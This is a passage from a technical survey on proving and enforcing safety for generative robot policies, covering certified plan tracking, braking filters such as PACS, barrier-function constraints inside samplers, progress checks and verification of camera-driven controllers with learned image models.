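Even with careful demonstrations, the errors must be very small before the theorems say anything useful about safety. Suppose the demonstrator always stays 15 cm from a stationary hand and the specification asks for 10 cm, so the policy may deviate by 5 cm. If $J$ is the expected sum of squared deviations over the run, in square metres, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a larger deviation:

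$$P(\text{more than 5 cm}) \le \frac{J}{0.05^2}$$

To bring this below 0.1%, $J$ must be at most $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Over 400 steps, that is a typical deviation of 0.08 mm per step. Block and colleagues' result needs a similar conversion because it applies to a single time step. A probability of 0.1% at each of 400 steps may add up to as much as 40% over the run.

The bounds are also averages over starting positions drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so they may not hold for every position. Zhang and colleagues leave the constants in their main bound unspecified, and nobody has checked whether the implicit internal model of a large trained policy is stable. A verifier can use the list of conditions from this work, above all the requirement that a low-level controller measurably pulls the robot back to its targets. An engineer can test that requirement without analysing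 the network.

### Checking a fixed list of commands

Chunks also make one part of verification easier. Once the sampler has finished, the chunk is a fixed list of commands, so predicting their effect requires only a model of the robot, its low-level controller and its surroundings. With $a = 0.9$ and disturbances of 1 mm, the arm stays within 10 mm of the predicted path. Before the motion starts, a program can check whether the whole region within 10 mm of that path is clear of the hand's possible positions. A policy that computes each command from the latest state has no such list, so a verifier has to bound its future commands by analyzing the network.

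Fewer calls also mean fewer places where a proof loses precision. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes earlier results on a taxiing aircraft in which a higher control frequency reduced the area that could be proved safe, because approximation errors accumulated at every step. Suppose that each bound on a network widens the computed set by 2% and nothing shrinks it. Over a 20-second run, 400 calls would widen the set by a factor of about 2,750, and 50 calls by a factor of 2.7. This comparison overstates the benefit of chunks, since a bound on 112 outputs is usually looser than a bound on seven, but it shows why feedback at every step does not always help a proof.

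However, the list exists only after the policy has seen the scene and sampled its noise. A check at that moment covers less than a second of motion and does not show that the next chunk will be safe, or even that a safe one will exist. The check also adds to the delay. If the robot keeps moving during the check, the check has to cover the part of the chunk that will run, including the extra commands the robot would use if the next chunk arrived late.

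## Certifying a sampled chunk and filtering it before execution

The methods with the strongest guarantees available today rely on a sampled chunk being a fixed list of commands. They leave the generator unverified, treat its output as a proposal, and verify the simpler system that executes it. If a proposal fails the check, the robot switches to a fallback that has already passed one.

### Tracking a sampled plan with a small network

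SaGe-MP, the method of Nath and colleagues, divides the work between two networks. A generative planner, which may have millions of neurons, proposes a plan, a list of states $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that the robot should pass through. A tracking controller with at most 100 neurons then steers the robot along it. At each step, the controller receives the differences between the next $N$ points of the plan and the robot's current state,

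$$e_k = [\,p_{k+1}-x_k,\; \dots,\; p_{k+N}-x_k\,]$$

and returns a command. It can be this small because it only corrects deviations and leaves the choice of route to the planner. In most of the experiments it has two hidden layers of eight units, and the same controller follows many different plans.

Once the plan is fixed, the control loop contains only the small controller and the robot's equations of motion, so the bound propagation described earlier for feedforward controllers applies. The method combines all the time steps (100 in the experiments) into one computation and propagates linear bounds through it for a box of starting states and a box of disturbances. This gives a set containing every state the robot could reach at each step. If every set avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, the robot is guaranteed to reach the goal without hitting an obstacle,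 from any starting state and under any disturbance in those boxes. This guarantee does not depend on sampling noise because the planner has already sampled the plan.

This works only if the controller is small. When Nath and colleagues directly bounded a planner with 756 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit, even though the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

The experiments used a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane past a round obstacle. Of 126 plans from a diffusion planner, 78.5% were safe when executed in open loop and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For 108 plans from a flow-matching planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. Tracking therefore removed about three quarters of the failures with the diffusion planner and about two fifths with the flow-matching planner. It cannot prevent a collision if the plan itself passes through the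 obstacle.

The certification step discards such plans and any others it cannot prove safe, so every remaining plan is safe from the whole starting box. Nath and colleagues report 100% safety for these selected plans, not for the planner. Selection can work even with a poor planner, as long as the planner sometimes produces a good plan. When a general vision-language model supplied the waypoints for a simulated wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 tracked plans were safe, but the method found several that it could certify.

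Another experiment compared bounds with random simulation. In a million simulated runs along one plan, the quadcopter hit the obstacle seven times. A test of 10,000 runs would have missed the problem with probability

$$(1 - 7\times10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.93$$

The computed sets overlapped the obstacle, which flagged the risk at once. The overlap alone would have been inconclusive, but the seven collisions confirm the risk. The method would discard the plan during certification even without that confirmation.

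Computing one certificate took about two minutes for the planar quadcopter and 36 minutes for a five-second flight of a quadcopter with 12 state variables. The starting box for that flight allowed 10 cm of error in each position coordinate and none in speed or orientation. A robot can't wait that long between chunks, so the method does this computation in advance.

### A library of certified plans

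Before deployment, the program draws plans from the generator, discards those that hit an obstacle, computes bounds for the rest and stores the ones that pass. At run time, the planner draws a fresh plan from the robot's actual starting state. The program finds the stored plan with the smallest squared distance to the fresh one, and the robot tracks that stored plan.

The robot uses the fresh plan only to choose a stored plan and never executes it, so a bad sample can lead to a poor choice but not to an uncertified motion. A library can also keep several modes. In one test, the planner sometimes went above the obstacle and sometimes below it, and two stored plans were enough to imitate it well.

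Nath and colleagues prove how large the library must be for the robot's motion to resemble what the planner asked for. Take a fresh plan, and let $p$ be the probability that another draw lands within a distance $\delta$ of it. Assume that the method can certify every plan that close. The probability that none of $C$ independent draws lands there is

$$(1-p)^C \le e^{-pC}$$

To keep this below $\alpha$, it is enough that

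$$C \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives $\ln 20 / 0.01 \approx 300$ draws. Processing them one at a time would take about ten hours for the planar quadcopter and a week for the one with 12 state variables, though a GPU can process several plans at once. The distance $\delta$ is the deviation the user tolerates in the robot's motion, divided by the largest factor by which the tracking loop can amplify a difference between two plans.

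However, $p$ can be tiny. Suppose plans vary in $m$ independent ways, and a random draw matches each of them closely enough one time in ten. Then $p = 0.1^m$. The 300 draws above correspond to $m = 2$, and $m = 6$ would require three million. If the library is too small, the robot may carry out a certified motion quite different from the one the planner proposed, though this does not make the robot unsafe. The theorem also assumes no disturbances, whereas the certificates allow for them.

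The certificates were tested only on quadcopters and wheeled vehicles, in experiments that did not involve contact with objects. A robot arm has to make contact, and its equations of motion change abruptly when the gripper closes on a cup. The certificates also take the positions of the robot and the obstacles as given. In a hardware test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a route from a camera image, and a wheeled robot followed it without leaving the computed sets. However, staying inside those sets does not guarantee that a robot will avoid an obstacle that the map puts in the wrong place.

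Plans outside the library have no certificate either. If the robot starts outside every certified box, or if an object has moved so that all the stored sets now run into it, the robot has no certified plan to execute. The motion bounds do not depend on the obstacles, so a program can check the stored sets against a new arrangement without recomputing them. In one experiment, this check took 0.12 seconds. That is fast enough when someone has moved the furniture, but by the time the check finishes, a person's hand moving at 1 metre per second is 12 cm from the position that was checked.

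### Braking along the intended path

A filter for robots that work beside people has to take new measurements while the chunk is running. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for diffusion and flow-matching policies, called path-consistent safety filtering (PACS).

1. The policy samples a chunk of joint displacements. The program adds them up from the measured joint angles to get a list of waypoints.
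2. A trajectory planner computes the fastest motion through the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds.
3. The filter then runs up to 1,000 times a second. Each time, it takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path to a standstill.
4. It computes all the space that the robot could occupy during the piece and the braking, allowing for tracking error. It also computes all the space that the person could occupy, allowing for measurement error, sensor delay, and a maximum speed and acceleration.
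5. If the person cannot reach the robot before it stops, the robot executes the piece, and the filter keeps the braking manoeuvre as its new fallback. Otherwise the robot executes the fallback from the last check that passed.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe state. At every later check, either a new braking manoeuvre passes or the robot can still use the previous one, which allows for anything the person could do within the assumed limits. The robot can therefore always stop safely, even if the next chunk is unsafe or arrives late.

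Suppose the gripper moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 2.5 cm in the 0.1 seconds it takes to stop. A hand moving towards it at 1 metre per second covers 10 cm in that time, so the gap must be at least 12.5 cm when braking starts. A sensor delay of 20 milliseconds adds another 2 cm for the hand, and measurement and tracking errors add more.

PACS guarantees that the robot is at rest before any contact can occur. This guarantee follows ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. PACS does not guarantee the 10 cm clearance in the example specification, because the person can still reach out and touch the robot after it has stopped. No filter could guarantee that clearance against a hand that moves faster than the arm can retreat.

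If the task involves touching the person, the filter can instead limit the robot's kinetic energy at contact. Römer and colleagues use limits of 0.265 joules for the person's hand if it is free to move away, 0.014 joules if the robot could clamp it against something, and 0.001 joules near the eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 51, 12 and 3 cm per second.

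The filter was tested on a Franka arm in three tasks, with 30 runs for each policy and setting. The arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, picked a block out of a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time steps in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
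| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

No run with PACS broke the safety rule, while every run without it did at some point. The differences in success are no larger than chance could produce in 30 runs.

Braking probably hurts performance so little because it keeps the arm on the path the policy chose. The policies in these tests receive camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so their input is much the same whether the arm has slowed down or is moving normally.

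The guarantee depends on several numbers that someone has to supply and check, including the person's maximum speed, the largest error in the measured position of the hand, and the largest tracking error of the arm. It also covers only the objects that the filter tracks, so if the tracking system misses the person's other hand, the filter does not brake for it.

### Control barrier functions

Many other filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is at least zero when the state is safe, and the filter requires every command to satisfy

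$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right-hand side.) This implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts in a safe state remains in one. For the hand example with a stationary hand, take $h = d - 0.1$, where $d$ is the distance in metres, and $\alpha = 2$ per second. At 30 cm the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second, at 15 cm at up to 0.1, and at 10 cm not at all.

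If the policy's command satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter solves a small quadratic program to find the closest command that satisfies the inequality. This is quick because the constraint is usually linear in the command. The version that Römer and colleagues tested took 0.64 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.20 for PACS.

The guarantee requires that some available command satisfies the inequality in every safe state. The function in the example fails this test for an arm with limited acceleration, because the arm may be approaching too fast to slow down in time. A valid function must account for the braking distance, and such functions are hard to find for robots with complicated dynamics. Training a network to act as the barrier function avoids the search but can lose the guarantee. Nath and colleagues tried one on a simulated wheeled vehicle,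 and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs were safe. They explain that training typically enforces the inequality only at sampled states.

A valid barrier function can still make the arm fail its task. The closest allowed command often points sideways, so the arm slides around the hand into positions the demonstrations never covered, and the policy has to continue from there. Römer and colleagues measured this effect on three simulated tasks with a sphere moving across the table: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They ran each task 100 times.

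| Setting | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectory, filter switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, standstill before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limited energy at contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The paper's abstract says that PACS outperforms barrier functions "by up to 68 %", which is the percentage-point difference between averages of 72% and 4%. But the barrier function had to meet the stricter rule, which allows no contact with a moving robot. When both methods are held to that rule, the gap is 65 points. On the real sorting task, PACS reached 80% and the barrier function 43%. The gap is still large, but the barrier function's higher score suggests that the simulated tasks were unusually hard for it.

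Another drawback, shown in the second row, is that average success fell from 91% to 70% even with the filter switched off, mostly on the square nut. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in converting gripper poses into joint angles. The real arm didn't need this conversion because its policies produced joint displacements directly.

PACS also benefits from planning over the whole chunk. A version that planned a separate motion for each command averaged 41% to 44%. Earlier filters of this kind stopped the arm at each target, which is slow when a chunk has many closely spaced targets.

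Barrier functions have an advantage when an obstacle is fixed. If the filter treats a vase on the intended path as an obstacle, braking leaves the arm waiting in front of it indefinitely, while a barrier function may steer the arm around it. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work.

### Constraints inside the sampler

A plan that avoids obstacles from the start would need less filtering. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, try to obtain one by applying a barrier condition while the sampler is still turning noise into a plan. They treat the sampler as a control loop, with the partly formed plan as its state. At each step, a quadratic program changes the sampler's movement of the waypoints as little as possible, so that the velocity $\nu_k$ of each waypoint $\tau_k$ satisfies

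$$\nabla b(\tau_k)\cdot \nu_k \ge -\varepsilon\,\big(b(\tau_k) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $b$ is at least zero outside the obstacle, and $\gamma$ is a small positive target. The target is necessary because the waypoints begin as noise and many of them start inside the obstacle. After denoising time $s$, the condition implies

$$b(s) \ge \gamma - \big(\gamma - b(0)\big)\,e^{-\varepsilon s}$$

If a waypoint starts at $b = -1$ and $\varepsilon s$ reaches 3 by the end of sampling, a target of $\gamma = 0.053$ is enough to raise $b$ to zero. The proof does not require a bound on the network over a set of inputs, because the program corrects each step after the network returns its output.

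Xiao and colleagues prove that every waypoint of the finished plan lies outside the obstacle, but the line between two waypoints may still cross it. Suppose a partly formed path runs straight through the centre of a round obstacle. The condition pushes each waypoint away from the centre, so those before the centre move back to the near side and those beyond it move on to the far side. Two neighbouring waypoints then sit on opposite sides of the obstacle. They call this a local trap, and leave safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier function.

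The tests used a simulated maze with obstacles that the training data did not avoid. The basic version met the constraints but produced traps in 100% of trials. A relaxed version, which tolerates violations early in the sampling, produced traps in 36% to 46% of trials. A time-varying version, which starts with a constraint loose enough for the noise to satisfy and then tightens it, produced them in 47% to 48%.

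The constraints lowered the average task score slightly, from 1.598 to between 1.519 and 1.588, but on a simulated arm with joint limits they raised the average reward from 0.650 to at least 0.800. With a general solver, 256 denoising steps take about 27 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the unconstrained sampler. When there are at most two constraints, a formula can replace the solver and cut the time to 1.8 seconds. Xiao and colleagues write that diffusion models are still too slow for real robots.

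Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, use a flow-matching planner and make the correction stronger as sampling nears its end. While a waypoint $s_k$ is inside the obstacle, so that $h(s_k) < 0$, the correction $u_k$ must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s_k)\cdot(v_k + u_k) \ge -\varphi(t)\,h(s_k), \qquad \varphi(t)\to\infty \text{ as } t\to 1$$

where $v_k$ is the planner's own velocity for that waypoint. With $\varphi(t) = 1/(1-t)$, for example, a waypoint that starts 8 cm inside the obstacle is at most 0.8 cm inside after nine tenths of the flow time, and outside or on the boundary at the end. Their theorem states that the finished plan is safe if $h$ is a valid barrier function, but their definition of "valid" already includes safety at the end. The growing factor is therefore what does the real work. It also assumes a continuous flow, which a sampler with a few steps only approximates.

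In 1,000 trials with a robot moving in two dimensions, all of the corrected plans were safe, compared with 11% from the same planner without the correction. For a Franka arm, the correction raised safety from 14% to 100%. Sampling took about 46% longer for the first robot and nearly three times as long for the arm, and the paths became less smooth. Some loss of smoothness is unavoidable because the uncorrected paths were almost straight and ran into the obstacles.

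Dai and colleagues also tested SafeDiffuser and got much worse results than its developers did. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) repeated the maze test too, in *SafeFlowMatcher*. The table shows all three sets of results.

| SafeDiffuser version | Traps in the original maze test | Traps in the SafeFlowMatcher maze test | Collision-free plans in the Safe Flow Matching tests (plane / arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
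| Basic | 100% | 100% | 5% / 68% |
| Relaxed | 36–46% | 72% | 9% / 39% |
| Time-varying | 47–48% | 69% | 16% / 69% |

The low figures in the last column are hard to reconcile with the theorem. SafeDiffuser has a target $\gamma$ because the initial noise is usually unsafe, so Dai and colleagues' criticism that it wrongly assumes safe initial noise does not fit the published method. In the repeat test by Yang and colleagues, the basic and relaxed versions met the constraint at every waypoint, while the time-varying one missed it slightly. The tests may have used different settings. They also measured different things, since a plan can meet the constraint at every waypoint and still collide in between. A safety theorem is therefore not enough to predict how often a method's plans are free of collisions.

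SafeFlowMatcher lets the sampler produce a rough plan without interference, usually in one step, and only then corrects it. The correction phase has its own time, from 0 to 1, and Yang and colleagues prove that a waypoint which still has $b = b_0 < \delta$ at time $t_w$ reaches the safe set, with margin $\delta$, no later than

$$t_w + \frac{(\delta - b_0)^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}$$

The method tolerates violations until $t_w$. With $b_0 = -0.24$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the second term is 0.5. If $t_w = 0.3$, the waypoint is safe by time $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$.

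In 100 maze trials, the corrected plans always met the constraint and contained no traps, and their average score was 1.632, the same as without constraints. This is probably because the correction starts from a nearly complete path, so it has to move only a few waypoints. With four correction steps, a plan took 23 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots. The advantage was smaller in simulated block stacking, where the method scored 0.76 and the alternatives scored 0.72 and 0.73, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

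All three methods correct each waypoint separately, so their theorems do not rule out jumps between waypoints. They also require the obstacle constraint to be a differentiable function of the waypoint, which is simple if the plan is a list of positions. If a chunk consists of motor torques, the positions depend on the robot's dynamics, so the constraint would need a model of those dynamics.

### Checking a chunk for progress

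A chunk can be safe and still achieve nothing, for instance by undoing what earlier chunks did. In *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics*, Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) check for progress instead of collisions. They define a task error $V$, such as the distance of a block from its target pose, and simulate each candidate chunk before the robot executes it. During the chunk, the error may rise to at most $(1+d)$ times its starting value, because a robot sometimes has to push a block the wrong way to get a better angle. By the end, the error must have fallen to at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the starting value.

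If every chunk passes, and the simulation matches reality, the error during the chunk that follows $k$ completed ones is at most

$$(1+d)(1-\gamma)^k\,V_0$$

With $d = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and an initial error of 10 cm, this gives 1.6 cm after ten chunks.

The simulator reports the error only at separate moments, so the check has to cover the gaps between them. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the error exceeds its allowed value at moment $i$, which is negative if the chunk is within the limit. If $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ over an interval of length $\Delta$, it never exceeds

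$$\frac{g_i + g_{i+1} + L\Delta}{2}$$

in that interval. Suppose $g$ is $-0.3$ and $-0.2$ at moments 0.1 seconds apart. With $L = 4$ the bound is $-0.05$, and the chunk passes. If the true rate can reach 6, the bound is $+0.05$, and the error may have exceeded the limit unnoticed.

The bound is guaranteed only if $L$ is a true upper limit. In the experiments, Paiola and colleagues estimate $L$ from the steepest change between nearby samples of the same simulation. A sudden contact between two samples can cause a faster change than any measured from the samples, so passing this check does not certify a chunk. They make this distinction too, calling the procedure "estimated verification".

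If a chunk fails, the program searches for a better noise vector for the sampler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. This raised success from 31.3% to 88.5% on Push-T, and from 77.0% to 86.0% on a simulated task of stacking three cubes. Nearly all of the gain comes from requiring progress by the end of the chunk, which alone gave 86.8% on Push-T and 86.0% on cube stacking. The limit on temporary setbacks mainly helped the robot keep the progress it had already made.

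The search stays within a range of typical noise lengths so that the motions resemble the demonstrations. In a separate comparison, removing this restriction raised success on Push-T from 86.5% to 96.0%, but also raised the share of motion unlike the training data from 11.3% to 34.1%.

The method is not ready for a real arm. It needs a simulator, the exact state of the scene and a hand-written error function. It takes seconds per chunk, and nothing in the scene can be allowed to move during that time. If the search finds no chunk that passes, the program executes the best one it has, so the check, unlike a safety filter, does not block bad chunks.

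### Safe motion without success

The filters that come with a proof enforce geometric limits, such as distances, joint angles and speeds. PACS prevented every violation in the feeding task, but the robot still failed in 11 of 30 runs. SaGe-MP also certifies that the robot arrives in a goal region, but that region is a set of the robot's own states. Reaching it may be the whole task for a quadcopter, but for an arm it would mean that the gripper is above the tray, not that the cup is standing on it.

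A collision filter can miss errors in how the robot handles objects. A gripper cannot pick up a block without touching it, so the filter has to exempt the block from its check. The filter then passes a chunk that crushes the block, drops it or picks up the wrong block. An engineer could add a limit on gripping force, but the right limit depends on the object, so the filter would have to identify what the gripper is holding.

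Stopping can also be harmful. PACS assumes that a robot at rest is safe, which is reasonable for an empty gripper beside a person's hand. But if an arm stops halfway through pouring boiling water, the water keeps flowing, and a filter that checks only distances and kinetic energy would report no violation.

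## Proving properties of a camera-driven robot with a learned image model

The certificates and filters above take the positions of the robot and its surroundings as given. A policy that reads camera images gets those positions only from the images, so a proof about the whole loop has to include the camera. The proof therefore needs a formula for the images the camera could take in every robot state. An engineer can define a keep-out zone around a hand in metres, but nobody can write down every image that could show a gripper 30 cm from a hand, because the images also depend on the light, the person's sleeve, the table and everything else in view. Geometric camera models exist for a few simple scenes, such as lane markings, but not for cluttered ones.

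One answer is to train a small generative model that draws an image from the state, and to use it as a stand-in for the camera. Verification tools can then bound the whole composition:

$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\; C(g(x_k, z_k))\big), \qquad z_k \in Z$$

Here $g$ is the image model, $C$ the controller and $D$ the equations of motion. The latent inputs $z_k$ represent everything about the image that the state does not determine, and the proof covers every value of $z_k$ in a box $Z$. The image is now an intermediate result inside one large network. With two state variables and two latents, the tool has to bound that network's output over a four-dimensional box, however many pixels the image has.

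### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

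The image model was a GAN trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its two latent variables mainly represent the position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verification tools required plain ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a second network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the GAN's images. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle across all latent values and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

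The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results hold only for images that the generator can produce.

The generator was trained with latents between $-1$ and $1$, but values near the edges often gave images with artefacts, so the proof covers only $-0.8$ to $0.8$. That leaves out 36% of the latent draws. The aircraft doesn't draw these latents when it flies, so the gap matters only if the remaining images miss something the camera sees. The same gap in a policy's sampler noise would be serious, because the robot does draw that noise when it runs.

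To test this, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. Cutting the latent range barely changed these distances. Another version of the generator did much worse because it produced only views that fall between two dashes of the centreline. A proof with that version would have left out much of what the camera sees, and might have been easier, since a generator with less variety gives smaller sets. All the images came from 200 metres of one runway, so the test cannot detect that rain or dusk is missing.

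### Bounding several steps at once

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two sources of looseness in this method, both familiar from feedforward controllers. The method reduces the steering angle to an interval, which loses the link between state and command, and it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. They address the first by including the equations of motion in the composition, so the tool bounds the next state directly. For the second, they unroll two or three control steps into one larger network and round only at the end. On the taxiing problem, the region where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition, and to 240 when they also unrolled two steps.

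The second test was emergency braking, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. It uses 32-by-32 greyscale images and 20 braking commands a second. The state consists of the distance (up to 60 metres) and the speed (up to 30 metres per second), divided into 10,000 cells. The GAN has four latent variables. In simulations, the car collided when starting from 3,463 of the cells. The analysis proved none of the remaining cells safe when it took one step at a time, 384 when it unrolled two steps, and 2,669 when it unrolled three.

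The one-step analysis failed completely because of rounding. A car that is 60 metres from the obstacle and almost stationary, in the cell for speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, advances at most 1.5 cm per step, but each cell is 60 cm long. When the computed set crosses slightly into the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable, with the same range of speeds. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set has reached the obstacle, although the car could have travelled at most 1.5 metres.

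Sending fewer commands makes the proof easier here too. At five commands per second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by only 4.4%. A policy that executes action chunks also uses fewer images per second, so a proof would need fewer copies of the image model.

### Removing the latent inputs

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, argue that latents make the reachable sets unnecessarily loose. A GAN's latent has no physical meaning, so there is no principled way to choose its range, and a wide range can make these sets grow drastically. Their deterministic world model, which has about 31,000 parameters, generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image for each state.

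Training penalizes the image model for two kinds of error. The first is the difference in pixel values between the real and generated images, with more weight on dark pixels, which usually belong to the objects that matter. The second is the difference between the controller's commands for the two images. This penalty helps because an image can look right and still lead to the wrong command. It also makes the image model specific to one controller, so a developer who retrains the controller should check the image model again.

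With the same starting boxes and verifier, the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. The image model and the controller network together still caused most of the remaining looseness, on average 67% to 78% depending on the benchmark, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

The tool splits the starting region into smaller boxes until it can decide whether the property holds in each one, so its results depend on which variable it splits. Choosing the variable that most affects the property can overlook one that matters later. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the property hardly depends on the cart's speed and a single image doesn't show it, but the speed changes where the cart appears in later images. The current version of the paper therefore uses action-guided splitting, which favours variables that make the controller's later actions diverge. With four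 uncertain variables, this left 8% of CartPole's starting region undecided, compared with 18% when the tool split the widest variable and 63% when it split the variable that most affected the property.

| Benchmark | Uncertain variables | Time limit | Time to decide 90% | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 400 s | 68 s | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 289 s | 4.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 800 s | 556 s | 8.2% |
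| Emergency braking | 4 | 800 s | not reached | 55.6% |

### A latent with a physical meaning

The team behind CLIPPER keeps the latent but ties it to something measurable. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) return to emergency braking, now with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's distance determines the geometry of the scene, and the altitude $z$ only rescales and shifts the values $h$ in each channel:

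$$h' = (1 + \gamma(z)) \odot h + \beta(z)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. The model applies this once to its last internal layer and once to the image. It has 28,591 parameters, and every operation in it is one that standard tools can bound.

On images held back from training, the smaller model scored 0.823 for structural similarity (1 means identical), while a GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because it received the true sun altitude for each image while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range.

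A cell passes if the car stops in time for every sun altitude in the range, even if the altitude changes at each step. The result is therefore not a probability, despite the word "stochastic", and it holds for any distribution of altitudes in that range, even an unknown one. The drawback is that the proof must also cover impossible cases, such as the sun moving from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second.

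The procedure first uses simulation to search for collisions from each cell. It then tries forward bounds with splitting, followed by unrolling, and finally works backwards from the collision. The table compares this procedure with the three-step method of Cai and colleagues on the same 10,000 cells. A cell is "unsafe" if the search found at least one collision from it.

| Image model and method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
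|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues report resolving over 80% of the colour benchmark, but this includes the unsafe cells, and they proved safety for 47%. Almost all the undecided cells are ones the procedure had not yet reached, and the team estimates that a complete run would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Working backwards decided 90% of the safe cells, while unrolling decided none.

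The colour result is also for a simplified controller. The original benchmark estimates the distance with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters, which the team replaced with a convolutional network of 98,000. In a separate test with about ten GPU-hours for each network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the convolutional network was less accurate, misjudging the distance by 38 cm on average, compared with 17 cm for the original.

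### Tighter sets or more images

The large gains of the deterministic model depend partly on the benchmarks. In CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, the simulator always draws the same image for the same state. A deterministic model can in principle reproduce all of these images, while the GAN's latents only add variation that the simulator's images don't have.

A camera can see the same robot position under many lighting conditions. If the training data include bright and dim images of one state, a deterministic model trained with squared error learns something close to their average, which the camera may never record. Similarly, a regressed action chunk can average paths to the left and right of a cup and go through it. Suppose a car stops 30 cm short of an obstacle in average light, but low sun makes its network overestimate the distance by 50 cm, so the car hits the obstacle. A proof that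 uses the deterministic model could wrongly conclude that the car is safe. If the image model included the sun's altitude as a latent variable, the reachable set would be wider and would include the collision, provided the model had learned how low sun changes the images.

A single latent still leaves out rain, headlights and obstacles of an unfamiliar colour. Each latent added to cover these makes the box larger and the proof slower. A deterministic model may be adequate for a factory cell with closed walls and fixed lamps, but its tighter sets would be misleading for a kitchen with a window, where daylight changes.

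### From the image model to the robot

All these proofs apply to a loop in which the image model replaces the camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their model matches simulated images, but they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. A proof could also cover every image within some pixel distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest this as future work, and for their small images it would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 132.

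An earlier version of the deterministic world model paper compares trajectories instead of images. Geng and colleagues start the real loop and the model loop from the same state and record the largest distance between them:

$$\delta = \max_{t \le T} \|s_t - \hat s_t\|_1$$

From many such pairs, conformal prediction computes a number $\Delta$ that $\delta$ exceeds with probability at most 5%. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. The proof about the model gives a set that contains the model's final state. If this set still lies inside the goal region after being enlarged by $\Delta$ in every direction, the real system reaches the goal with probability at least 95%.

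Even a small $\Delta$ can sharply reduce how many cells the proof covers. In CartPole, the goal is to keep the pole within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright, and $\Delta$ was 0.093 radians. The model's own set therefore had to stay within 0.116 radians, or 6.7 degrees. The enlargement reduced the proof's coverage from 85% to 13% of the cells from which all sampled runs succeeded. Coverage fell less for Pendulum (from 93% to 65%) and MountainCar (from 96% to 94%).

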